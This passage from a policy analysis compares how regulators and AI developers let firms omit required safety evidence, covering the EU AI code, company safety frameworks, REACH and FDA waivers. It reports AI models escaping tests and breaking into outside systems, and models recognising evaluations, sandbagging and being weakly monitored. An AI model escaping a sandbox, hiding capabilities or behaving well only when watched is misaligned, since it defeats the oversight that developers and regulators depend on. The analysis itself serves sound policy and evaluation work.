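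### When one score is slightly higher

In another invented case, a new model answers 310 of 500 questions (62%) correctly on a biology benchmark, and its reference model answered 305 (61%). The new model scores lower than the reference model on every other relevant benchmark.

The developer can't average the results, because the Code requires every score to be equal or lower. Whether the extra five correct answers matter depends on the margin of error. If the questions are a random sample of possible ones, a score of 61% has a standard error of √(0.61 × 0.39 / 500), or about 2.2 percentage points, so the one-point gap could easily be chance.

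That doesn't settle whether the margin is "negligible". With 100 questions, the standard error would be about 4.9 points, so a developer that treated any gap within the statistical error as negligible could excuse a larger increase by using fewer questions. The required safety margin should prevent this. A cautious developer would run more questions if the new model might plausibly be better than the reference. But the Code doesn't set a confidence level or a maximum gap, so a less cautious developer could choose a more convenient threshold.

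The developer can disregard even a real increase if it is minor and does not materially raise the risk. That is reasonable if the model has learned a few more facts from a school textbook, but less so if the five questions concern a step that had previously stopped amateurs from making a weapon. The developer makes this judgement and also chooses which benchmarks are relevant. An old benchmark on which both models score 99% would show no increase, although the requirement for state-of-the-art benchmarks should exclude it.

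### What the AI Office sees and can do

Neither exemption needs prior approval. The developer must explain its use of either one in a Model Report, which is normally due to the AI Office by the time the model goes on the market. REACH, by contrast, is vague about the duty to explain a claim that a test is impossible.

A model could still be on sale for three weeks before the AI Office learns why the developer omitted outside evaluation. If the Office considers a developer to be acting in good faith, the developer can send an interim report and deliver the full one up to 15 business days later. In the interim report, the developer must explain why the risks are acceptable and say whether outside evaluators informed the decision, but it doesn't have to justify omitting them.

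The Code does not require anyone to publish how often developers use either exemption, so outsiders have no equivalent of the FDA's waiver counts. The published summary of a Model Report has to include only a high-level description of the results and safety measures.

The AI Office has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that regulators can also ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

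The Commission can also arrange the missing evaluation itself. The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since 10 August, lets it demand access to a model's source code, parameters and computing infrastructure, including more access than the developer's own employees have. It can require the developer to switch off logging of the evaluators' activity. It can appoint independent experts, after considering any contracts they have had with the developer over at least the previous 12 months. A developer that claims it could find no evaluator, or that an evaluation would add nothing, therefore risks having the Commission test that claim directly. ECHA, by contrast, normally orders the firm to supply the missing study.

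It is not known how often the Commission will do this. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. According to Soares, the office asked how developers protect their models, allow independent outside testing and monitor models after release. The AI Office should learn from the replies how developers have applied Appendix 3.5.

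The AI Office is also working on what counts as a qualified evaluator. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a July 2026 workshop on a system for scoring evaluators' qualifications and independence. The organisers selected 20 organisations, partly for their demonstrated experience of evaluating general-purpose AI models and their systemic risks. A developer that claims it could not find a qualified evaluator would now have to explain why none of these 20 was suitable. It might be able to do so, since some may lack expertise in a particular risk, not be independent enough or have no staff available.

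A system for scoring evaluators would make it easier to check a developer's claim that it could not find a qualified one. But if the required score is too high, fewer evaluators will qualify, and developers will more often be able to truthfully report that they found none. Using modestly qualified evaluators may be better than granting an exemption, provided that the AI Office knows the evaluators' limits.

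### Whether the Act covers models still in testing

The AI Act also has an exemption for research, which is much broader than anything in Appendix 3.5. A developer that omits an outside evaluation under the Code must still do its own and explain the omission. If the research exemption applies, the Act doesn't require the developer to supply any evidence.

Events in 2026 made the code's limits urgent. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had escaped a test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic reported that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. According to Soares, Google disclosed in September that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a cybersecurity test. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the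 EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both had already volunteered documents, which the AI Office judged insufficient.

*Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) identifies Articles 2(6) and 2(8) as possible obstacles to applying the Act to models that a company uses only internally. Article 2(6) excludes models that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. The law firm CMS notes in *General-purpose AI models* that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market.

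Developers can argue that the incidents happened during this kind of testing. The Act regulates products, and these models were not yet on sale. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher whom Soares interviewed, thinks applying the AI Office's powers to unreleased models raises "complex interpretive questions". Several of those powers, such as withdrawal and recall, make sense only for a model on the market.

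The Commission says the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks runs from the start of a model's main training run until its retirement. On this view, a company can break the law by assessing risks badly during development, even if the damage occurs in a test. The Commission also appears to have applied this view to incident reporting. Soares reports that the Commission acknowledged that OpenAI failed to submit a report the Act required after models escaped a test in May and interacted with RubyGems, a software distribution service.

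The Commission's reading is easier to defend for a model that later goes on sale than for one that never leaves the company. According to OpenAI's technical report, an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face attack. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that such models may still fall under the Act. The law firm Weil considers purely internal models generally outside it, provided they are not essential to providing a product or service and do not affect individuals' rights. A research model that helps build a commercial one might fail the first condition, and one that breaks into a platform holding people's data might fail the second.

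The exception for real-world testing could also matter, because the developers intended to run controlled tests but their agents acted on other companies' live systems. A rule based on intention would let a developer with a badly secured laboratory keep the exemption, while a rule based on actual effects could deny it to a careful developer after an accident. Gori raises a similar problem in product liability law and asks whether it should be enough for a company to say it didn't want the incident, or whether regulators should examine what it did to prevent one.

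As of 6 December 2026, the Commission was still assessing the two companies' replies. Stanciuc cites a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could open that month or be delayed until January, and that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

A win for the Commission would not necessarily lead to outside evaluation. The Code requires the evaluations in Appendix 3 only as part of a full risk assessment, which a developer must complete before it puts a model on the market and repeat when certain later changes occur. During development, it can use lighter tests that don't have to meet Appendix 3. A developer that keeps its most capable model for internal use could therefore follow the Code without ever needing an exemption from outside evaluation for that model.

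## AI developers' own frameworks: tests skipped, replaced or found uninformative

AI developers also test their models under their own written policies, called frontier AI safety frameworks, which describe the dangerous capabilities they test for and what they do about the results. Each developer sets its own evidence requirements, decides when it can omit some of the evidence, and can amend the policy if it proves inconvenient. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish and follow a framework, but they still choose most of its contents.

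### How the frameworks leave room for omissions

REACH lists the tests a firm must run and the reasons it may omit them. Anthropic and OpenAI instead give themselves discretion mainly through how their frameworks define what needs testing.

Anthropic's original 2023 policy specified evaluations in advance. In October 2024 the company dropped that approach and committed to making a case that each model was far enough from a dangerous threshold. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), fixed tests can miss new risks or be too cautious, and the most accurate tests change too often for the board to approve them in advance.

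These are good reasons. But a company with no list of required tests doesn't have to claim an exemption when it drops a test, and outsiders can discover the omission only by comparing one report with the next.

Under version 3.4 of the policy, in force since July 2026, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. A model released between reports needs its own analysis only if Anthropic considers it "significantly more capable" than every model it has already analysed. This rule is like the similarity exemption in the EU code, but without the benchmarks or the safety margin.

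OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) concentrates testing on three "Tracked Categories": biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. A risk must meet five criteria to be tracked, one of which is that OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential harm. A risk that nobody knows how to measure therefore gets less routine testing. In effect, this exempts a whole category of risk because testing is impossible or difficult, and OpenAI never has to claim the exemption for a particular model. OpenAI does promise further research on some of the excluded risks, including nuclear weapons and models that copy themselves.

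The same revision removed persuasion from the list of tracked risks. Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) reported that the company no longer treated mass manipulation as a critical risk. But the EU code requires developers to consider it, so OpenAI can't drop the subject entirely in Europe.

The table gives the main clauses that let the two companies omit or reduce something.

| Clause | Who decides | What the company publishes |
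|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: no separate analysis of a new public model unless it is significantly more capable | Anthropic | A regular risk report covering all its public models |
| Anthropic: no compulsory outside review unless a model can automate AI research and the public report is significantly redacted | Anthropic judges the model; its chief executive, responsible scaling officer, board or trust can judge the redactions | The existence of each redaction, usually with a brief reason |
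| Anthropic: rivals' risks can help justify going ahead | The board and the trust, if the argument plays a major role | A comparison with competitors and its part in the decision |
| OpenAI: no routine tracking of risks that fail any of the five criteria | OpenAI | Its list of categories |
| OpenAI: weaker safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones | OpenAI's leadership, advised by an internal safety group | An acknowledgement of the change and information showing that its safeguards are still stronger |

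The trust in the table is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose Anthropic's directors. It can also demand an outside review and must approve the reviewers. Otherwise, the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate, then inform the board and the trust.

### When a rival is less careful

To lower its safeguards under its clause about rivals, OpenAI must rigorously confirm that another developer has released a system with "High" or "Critical" capabilities and without comparable safeguards. It must also conclude that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it must stay more protective than the rival.

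This clause covers safeguards and doesn't justify skipping a test. A rival's carelessness doesn't make an evaluation of OpenAI's model less informative, and OpenAI would need good evaluations to show that the overall risk had not risen.

Google DeepMind left itself more freedom in the February 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, setting no conditions as specific as OpenAI's. It described some of the measures as recommendations for the whole industry, because they would do little good if only one company took them, and said its own adoption of the protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

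In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever its competitors did. It argues that if careful developers pause while careless ones continue, the careless ones will set the pace and the world may be less safe. Anthropic now commits to delaying a highly capable model if it has a clear lead, or if it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors can make a strong case for safety and its own measures fall short of theirs. It makes no such commitment if a competitor is close behind and careless, though it says it would "strongly consider" pausing.

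The argument may be correct, but every developer can make it about the others. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) that the policy advocate Nathan Calvin criticized the company for the change. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

### Two missing reports in 2025

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to software developers on 14 April 2025 without a system card, the report that normally describes a model's safety tests. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that the company would not publish one because GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model". When OpenAI added the model to ChatGPT in May, Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said that GPT-4.1 introduced no new ways of interacting with the model and was no more intelligent than o3, another OpenAI model.

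This claim of inappropriateness is based on similarity, and it may well have been true. If o3 could not help someone build a weapon, a weaker model probably couldn't either. But OpenAI released o3 and its system card two days after GPT-4.1, so customers could not check the comparison when GPT-4.1 launched. GPT-4.1 also beat some of OpenAI's earlier models at programming, and a model can be weaker overall but stronger at one dangerous task.

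Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and published its model card, a similar report, about three weeks later. Tulsee Doshi, who led the product, told TechCrunch that Google regarded the release as "experimental", had already tested the model's safety and would publish the card when the model became generally available. In effect, Google deferred publication without setting a date.

A delay would be reasonable for a trial with a few hundred selected users, but Google offered the model to paying subscribers at once and to everyone else within days. The label "experimental" described the company's plans for the product and had little to do with how many people could misuse it. Google's later technical report on the Gemini 2.5 models supplied some of the missing information, stating that the model had reached an early-warning threshold for cyberattacks, though not the critical level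 itself.

In both cases the public had no report, but the company may still have run the tests. Nobody outside the company could tell whether it had, and neither company had to show a regulator what it had done.

### Acting as if a model had crossed the threshold

Anthropic was more cautious when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It applied its ASL-3 protections, which include stronger security against theft of the model and filters meant to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that the model was dangerous enough to require these protections, but could no longer rule this out. In one trial, people who used the model wrote plans for acquiring biological weapons that scored about two and a half times as high as those of people who had only the internet.

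OpenAI did much the same in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and carry out tasks. Its threshold for a "High" rating was the ability to meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the agent could do this, but it adopted the rating and the associated safeguards.

Both decisions are adverse defaults, like the capital charge for missing prices, except that the companies imposed them on themselves. They also let the companies avoid arguing over whether a model helps people make a biological weapon. That question can't be settled ethically, because a conclusive test would require someone to make one.

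A company will accept an adverse default more readily if it can already meet the stricter standard. Anthropic had the filters and security measures ready, so it could keep selling Opus 4. Crossing OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks would be much more disruptive, because its framework requires the company to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards.

In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, an upcoming model. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) attributes this conclusion to internal evaluations over the previous few days and to expert assessments. The table of thresholds in OpenAI's framework prescribes a halt for a model with critical capabilities, but doesn't mention a model that only might have them. If a halt depended on proof, OpenAI would have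 a reason to stop testing while the answer was still uncertain. To its credit, OpenAI disclosed the doubt before releasing the model.

In February 2026, Anthropic's policy required a written case about misalignment, meaning a model's pursuit of goals its developer didn't intend, once a model could fully automate entry-level AI research work. Anthropic (2026) determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed that threshold, but acknowledged that ruling it out was becoming harder and needed assessments "more subjective than we would like". It still published the substitute evidence, a report on the risk of sabotage, as it had promised to do for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

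### When a test has become too easy

A test is saturated when models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer show how much their abilities differ. Suppose one model completes 48 of 50 programming tasks and its successor completes 49. The successor might be only slightly better, or it might be able to do a month of research unaided, and its score would be the same in either case. Running the test on a third model would add almost no information, so a developer would be correct to call the test inappropriate.

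Developers use capability tests mainly to show that a model can't do something dangerous, and only a poor score shows that. When a model saturates a test, the developer loses a reason to think the risk is low. A company that drops the test should therefore have to replace it or assume that the model has the capability.

The *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card*, which Anthropic published in February 2026, reports that the model had saturated most of the company's automated tests of AI research ability, so they no longer helped rule out that it had reached the threshold. Anthropic relied largely on a survey of 16 of its staff, none of whom thought better tools could turn the model into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months.

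Although staff who use a model every day know things that no test measures, 16 employees are a small sample. They also have an interest in the company's success, and their answers depend on what they imagine a junior researcher does. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the automated-research part of Anthropic's February risk report, which also covered Opus 4.6. In May, METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about that risk.

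*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on the company's next report, notes that Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence because its best task-based tests had saturated.

Under Anthropic's current definition, a model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic also counts the threshold as crossed if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. Doubling means two years' progress in one year, measured against the fastest sustained rate Anthropic has seen without much help from AI. Neither criterion relies on a set of tasks that models could saturate.

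This is a more direct measure of what matters than a programming test, but its warning may come late because a trend takes time to show up. Anthropic also has to judge how much of the acceleration is due to AI and how much to more staff or computing power. In July 2026 it clarified that the threshold is not met if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if it would have been dramatically slower without AI. Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

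Companies sometimes replace a test before it saturates because they have found a better one. In 2024 Anthropic reported that it had changed its test of whether a model could act autonomously, although its policy could be read as requiring an amendment first. It also reported that a round of evaluations was three days late and that some tests had omitted basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. The omitted techniques deserve the most attention because a weakly run test can make a model look safer than it is without anyone having to claim an exemption.

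### When a model recognises the test

Tests of a model's behaviour can also be uninformative if the model recognises that a scenario is artificial. It may behave well because it expects someone to be watching, so its good behaviour is weak evidence of what it would do in ordinary use. Bad behaviour is still informative, because a model that attempts sabotage even when it suspects a test gives no grounds for trusting it elsewhere.

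Annex XI of REACH also accepts an alarming result from some laboratory tests more readily than a reassuring one. By the same reasoning, an AI developer can't declare a whole test inappropriate just because the model sometimes recognises it as a test. The developer can stop counting good results as strong evidence of safety and keep looking for bad ones.

According to the Claude Opus 4.6 system card, Apollo Research, an outside evaluator that tests models for deceptive behaviour, tried an early version of the model and found no egregious misalignment, but the model often remarked that it was being tested. Apollo decided not to give a formal assessment because it didn't think it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, which would have taken considerable time.

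Apollo's reason combines inappropriateness with difficulty, because the existing tests were not informative enough but better ones seemed possible. A company that recorded only that the tests were uninformative would leave out the more useful fact that someone could have improved them. Apollo also had less reason than a developer to exaggerate, since declining the work did not help it sell a model.

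METR (2026) raised the same concern in its March review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6. Its main disagreement with the report was that the model's awareness of tests might weaken the assessment of the model's alignment. Anthropic revised this report and the February risk report, and METR reviewed the changes. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that such awareness "may be more prevalent than we believe".

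When a model may suspect it is being tested, developers can make scenarios more realistic, watch what the model does in real use, or suppress the internal activity associated with that suspicion and see whether behaviour changes. When Anthropic suppressed this activity in Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, misbehaviour increased somewhat. The result can't give the true rate in ordinary use, because the intervention may have other effects, but it showed that the original scores were probably too favourable.

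OpenAI's framework also addresses sandbagging, in which a model performs differently in a test than under real conditions, for example by deliberately doing badly. OpenAI must find a way to draw out the model's full ability or use "a conservative upper bound" on what it could have scored. This is a sensible adverse default for a single result, since the company can keep the test but must not assume a low score is accurate. The framework doesn't specify how to calculate the bound, so a lenient estimate could still understate the model's ability.

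### METR's reviews of Anthropic's August report

In the August report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk posed by misaligned models from "very low" to "low". It argues, in part, that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe misalignment affecting all their behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably prevent much of the harm.

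Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, gave METR's view in October. Their best guess was that the risk had indeed been low in July, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and its efforts to train the models well. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

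That distinction matters because an argument from limited capability stops being valid as models improve. It also depends on capability tests, which tend to saturate. Even if Anthropic is right about the current risk, its method could lead to the same reassuring conclusion about a more dangerous model.

METR had read the internal version of the report, which included examples that Anthropic withheld from the public. Those examples made METR think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had good reasons for withholding each example, but readers of the public version would have formed too favourable a view of one of the main safeguards.

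Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the report, so they could not check it against Anthropic's records. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review, but it made no redactions and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. A negative review is fairly credible when it is published even though the company could have vetoed it. As a general arrangement, a company veto would still be a serious weakness, because readers never learn about blocked reviews.

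METR had much more access for its work on automated research. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Disagreements like this can matter because, under Anthropic's policy, a model crossing the automated-research threshold is one of the two conditions for compulsory outside review, and Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed it.

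METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out the same day. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

That is a serious reason, since information about how to automate AI research could worsen the race that the assessment was meant to examine. But the public can't check the redacted evidence and has to rely on METR's judgement. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers can at least see how much is missing.

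### What California and New York require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) applies its main duties to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework describing how they assess catastrophic risks, set thresholds, use outside evaluators and manage the risks of using models internally. If they change the framework materially, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

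When such a developer releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and state how far outside evaluators were involved. The law doesn't list required tests or make developers explain why they omitted one, so a developer can comply by making few commitments and keeping them. The law does prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

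Because the law makes a framework binding, companies have a reason to leave their more ambitious promises out of it. Anthropic addresses SB 53's requirements in a separate compliance framework, which Calvin criticised as weaker than the main policy and said contained no binding provisions on internal use of models. OpenAI (2026) also published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* in May, which applies relevant parts of its *Preparedness Framework* to Californian and EU requirements. Separate documents can be convenient when laws define risk differently, but they also mean that a company could break a promise in its best-known policy without necessarily breaking the law.

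SB 53 would have made the two omissions of 2025 harder, but perhaps not impossible, to defend. It defines a frontier model by the computing power used in training, so OpenAI would have needed a figure for that computing power to show that GPT-4.1 wasn't one. It requires the report by the time of release, which would have ruled out Google's three-week delay. But access given primarily to develop or evaluate a model doesn't count as a release, and a company could try to describe an "experimental" version that way, though the argument should fail if the version is open to millions of potential users.

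The law is stricter about redactions. A developer may redact its required documents only where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as those concerns allow, and it must keep the unredacted information for five years. Anthropic's own policy gives an open-ended list of reasons for redacting risk reports, and the company only "aims" to provide a brief justification.

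An investigator could therefore recover what the company withheld and compare it with the stated reason. If the company never ran the test, there would be nothing to redact or recover, so SB 53 requires a better explanation for withholding a result than for not having one.

As amended, New York's RAISE Act largely follows California's approach. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and its main duties start in January 2027. Developers will have to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days under California's ordinary rule. A new office within the state's financial regulator will oversee developers, and penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A dedicated office may gain enough expertise to question a thin framework, though New York, like California, leaves developers to write their own.

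### What the federal bills would add

Three major proposals in Congress, none of which is law, would take some of these decisions away from the companies. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the AI policy publication Transformer, compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models and allow the government to block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

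Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. An official could then reject the developer's claim that a test was uninformative, as the FDA can refuse a paediatric waiver. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, so developers might keep more freedom to decide what evidence is enough.

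The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. These evaluators could check whether a test was saturated and what a better one would cost. The draft would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm others, which would give them a reason to run informative tests even if no rule specifies them. Most of its measures would not start for 18 months.

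Anthropic circulated its own draft bill, which leaked. Mowshowitz describes it as a variation on the FRONTIER Act, stronger in some respects and weaker in others, that would have overridden much state law. Depending on its final wording, a federal law like this could override California's duty to justify redactions when no federal regulator had yet decided what to require instead.

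## What the cases share, where they differ, and which checks change behaviour

The table compares twelve clauses that let a firm omit evidence, ending with those in the policies that AI developers write for themselves. The row on children's medicines in Europe reflects the 2026 reform.

| Clause | Ground allowed | Who decides | Timing of review | Burden of proof | Substitute evidence | Publicity | Expiry |
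|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU devices, Article 61(10) | Clinical data "not deemed appropriate" | Manufacturer, then sometimes a notified body | Before sale for sampled files; later or never for others | Manufacturer | Non-clinical tests that are adequate alone | No rule in the paragraph | No date |
| US paediatric waiver | Studies impossible or highly impracticable; drug unsafe or ineffective; little benefit and little use; failed formulation | FDA | Before approval | Company | None, but known dangers go on the label | Counts by ground; submissions on failed formulations | No date |
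| EU paediatric waiver | Medicine unsafe or ineffective; adult-only disease; no significant benefit | EMA | Before approval | Company | None | Public list, decisions and yearly counts | EMA can revoke, with 36 months' notice |
| EU exceptional circumstances | Rarity; state of science; ethics | EU authorities | Before sale | Company | Later studies, if the authorities require them | Assessment and reasons | Five years, reassessed yearly |
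| US Animal Rule | Human efficacy trials unethical and field trials not feasible | FDA | Before sale | Company | Animal data on efficacy, human data on safety | Notice to patients | Human study due if an emergency allows one |
| REACH, Annex XI | Test unnecessary; test impossible; negligible exposure | Firm, then perhaps ECHA | After registration, if at all | Firm | Other data or an exposure assessment; none named for impossibility | No rule in the annex | No date |
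| IAS 8 | Impracticable after every reasonable effort | Company | At the audit | Company | Recalculation from the earliest possible date | Reasons in the accounts | Covers only periods without data |
| Accounts of smaller companies | Undue cost or effort | Managers | After the decision, if at all | Company | No general rule | Reasons in the accounts | New judgement each time |
| Basel price test | No reason needed | Count of real prices | Continuing | Bank | Capital against a stress loss | No rule on reasons | When enough prices exist |
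| EU AI code, similarity | Model as safe as a reference model | Developer | After the developer relies on it | Developer | Comparison with the reference model | AI Office only | Six months after the reference loses its status |
| EU AI code, failed search | No qualified evaluator found | Developer | After the developer relies on it | Developer | Allowance for uncertainty; outside access after release | AI Office only | No date |
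| AI developers' frameworks | Whatever the developer writes | Developer | Usually none by a regulator | Set by the developer | Varies | Reports, often redacted | Developer can amend |

Almost every clause puts the burden of proof on the firm, so the burden can't explain why some regimes work better than others. The regimes differ more in whether anyone outside the firm reads its argument for an exemption before the product goes on sale, and whether the public ever sees that argument.

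Advance approval and publication tend to go together. Medicines regulators approve exemptions in advance and publish reasons or counts. Makers of low-risk devices and AI developers often act on their own judgement without advance approval, and give their reasons only to a notified body or a regulator. Publication helps most when no official has checked the claim, so the opposite arrangement would make more sense. Accounting comes closest to it, because managers decide for themselves that a recalculation is impracticable, but anyone who reads the accounts can see why.

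### How the wording of a ground changes the argument

When a clause combines several grounds for exemption, a firm can cite it without choosing one. This makes the FDA's waiver counts hard to interpret. The EMA's yearly summaries should be clearer, because the European rules treat adult-only diseases as a separate ground.

Reviewers also know what to look up when a rule lists separate grounds for exemption. The chemical importer SNF claimed that a test was impossible, and the deciding question was whether its chemical was organic. If a manufacturer instead calls clinical data "not appropriate", the reviewer first has to work out which ground it means.

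Separate grounds for exemption don't prevent weak claims. REACH has had them since 2006, and German researchers still found many unconvincing arguments in dossiers from the 2010s. Separating the grounds does make firms' claims easier to check and count, but the regimes differ in too many other ways to show whether it also makes firms more honest.

Some clauses base the exemption on the evidence itself, and others on the firm's effort to get it. Under Team-NB's reading of the device rules, the exemption depends on whether non-clinical methods can verify each critical parameter. Under IAS 8 and the AI code's rule on failed searches, it depends on what the firm did. Effort is easier to document, because a company can produce dated letters and invoices, but it is also easier to fake. For example, a developer can build up a long record of advertising for evaluators while offering terms nobody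 would accept.

A firm should not have to try to get evidence that would be useless. Its effort matters when it claims that the evidence is impossible to get. Such claims are most reliable when the obstacle is outside the firm's control, which REACH requires but IAS 8 does not.

A closed list replaces some of the argument with a fact that can be looked up, such as how well a chemical dissolves. Without a list, the reviewer has to judge each case, and the more judgement an argument needs, the less often an outsider can settle it. The German researchers had this problem with weight-of-evidence claims.

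Lists can spread errors and go out of date. The most common invalid reason in the FDA's early waivers came from an outdated form, so one drafting error affected many decisions. Waivers based on the adult disease became outdated as science advanced. Lists suit facts that seldom change, and someone has to keep them current.

### When a false claim pays

Imagine a firm that knows its claim is false. It saves S, the cost of the test. With probability p, the regulator checks the claim and rejects it. The firm must then run the test after all, at a cost of K, and pay a penalty of F. If the firm cares only about money, the false claim pays when

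S > p(K + F)

As an invented example, suppose a test costs €400,000 whether the firm runs it now or later, and the regulator checks one exemption claim in five. Without a penalty, a firm that makes a false claim saves €400,000 now and pays €80,000 on average later. The penalty would have to be at least €1.6 million to remove the gain, because 0.2 × (€400,000 + €1,600,000) = €400,000.

| Chance of being caught | Penalty that removes the gain |
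|---|---|
| 5% | €7.6 million |
| 10% | €3.6 million |
| 20% | €1.6 million |
| 50% | €400,000 |
| 90% | About €44,000 |

A one-in-five chance of a check is realistic. ECHA has checked slightly more than a fifth of registrations, but it targets dossiers with likely gaps, so a firm whose dossier has no obvious gaps probably faces a lower chance. A check can also miss a false claim. If the regulator reads a fifth of the claims but recognises only half of the false ones it reads, the chance of being caught falls to 10%.

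Small fines work only if the firm is almost certain to be caught. With these figures, a €50,000 fine would remove the gain only if the chance of being caught were at least 89%. The SEC's penalties for incomplete explanations of late accounts were about that size, but within days those companies themselves announced the restatements they had left out.

The formula leaves out some of the benefits of a false claim. Even if a later check is certain, postponing a €400,000 payment for three years is worth about €54,000 at 5% interest, and the firm can sell the product in the meantime. The firm may also avoid a bad test result. If the test has a one-in-ten chance of revealing a danger that would cost €10 million in sales, the expected loss is €1 million, more than the cost of the test. Adding that loss to both S and K raises the necessary penalty from €1.6 million to €5.6 million. However, many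 firms wouldn't make a claim they knew was false, even if it would be profitable.

Prior approval raises p towards one and moves the check to before the firm has gained anything. If reviewers catch nine in ten false claims, the firm still gains an average of €40,000 from making one. But a refusal can delay the product's launch, and if that delay costs the firm more than about €44,000, a false claim no longer pays. The regulator then doesn't need a fine, though it needs enough staff to read every claim, including the honest ones. Those staff can make mistakes, as the FDA did in nearly a third of the early paediatric waivers it re-examined.

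An adverse default removes p from the calculation, because the firm bears a known cost for a missing test whatever its reason for omitting it. Suppose the default costs the firm €600,000, a favourable result would remove that cost, and the test costs €400,000. A firm that thinks it has a 90% chance of a favourable result expects the test to save €540,000, so it runs the test. A firm that puts its chances at 50% expects to save only €300,000, so it accepts the default. The firms that skip the test are therefore mostly those with more reason to fear the result. An adverse assumption seems about right for them, but it is unfair to a firm whose test would be uninformative.

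Publication lets other people look for false claims. If competitors and researchers have a 30% chance of exposing one, independently of the regulator's 20%, the combined chance is 44% and the necessary penalty falls to about €509,000. The added chance of exposure depends on readers who know the subject and have a reason to speak up. A competitor that makes the same false claim will probably keep quiet.

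### Clean Air Act exemptions by email

In 2025 the US government offered exemptions with hardly any check on the companies' claims. Section 112(i)(4) of the Clean Air Act lets the president exempt a source of hazardous air pollution from a standard for a renewable period of up to two years, if the technology to meet the standard is "not available" and the exemption is in the interests of national security. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Clean Air Act Section 112 Presidential Exemption Information* (2025) invited companies to apply by email by 31 March and explain how they met both conditions.

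These exemptions aren't in the table because they excuse emission limits rather than evidence, though some also affect evidence. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), a campaign group involved in lawsuits against the exemptions, reports that they let plants that sterilise medical equipment skip continuous emissions monitoring and quarterly reports. In the proclamation on chemical plants, quoted in BIC Magazine, the president describes much of the necessary testing and monitoring technology as "not practically available".

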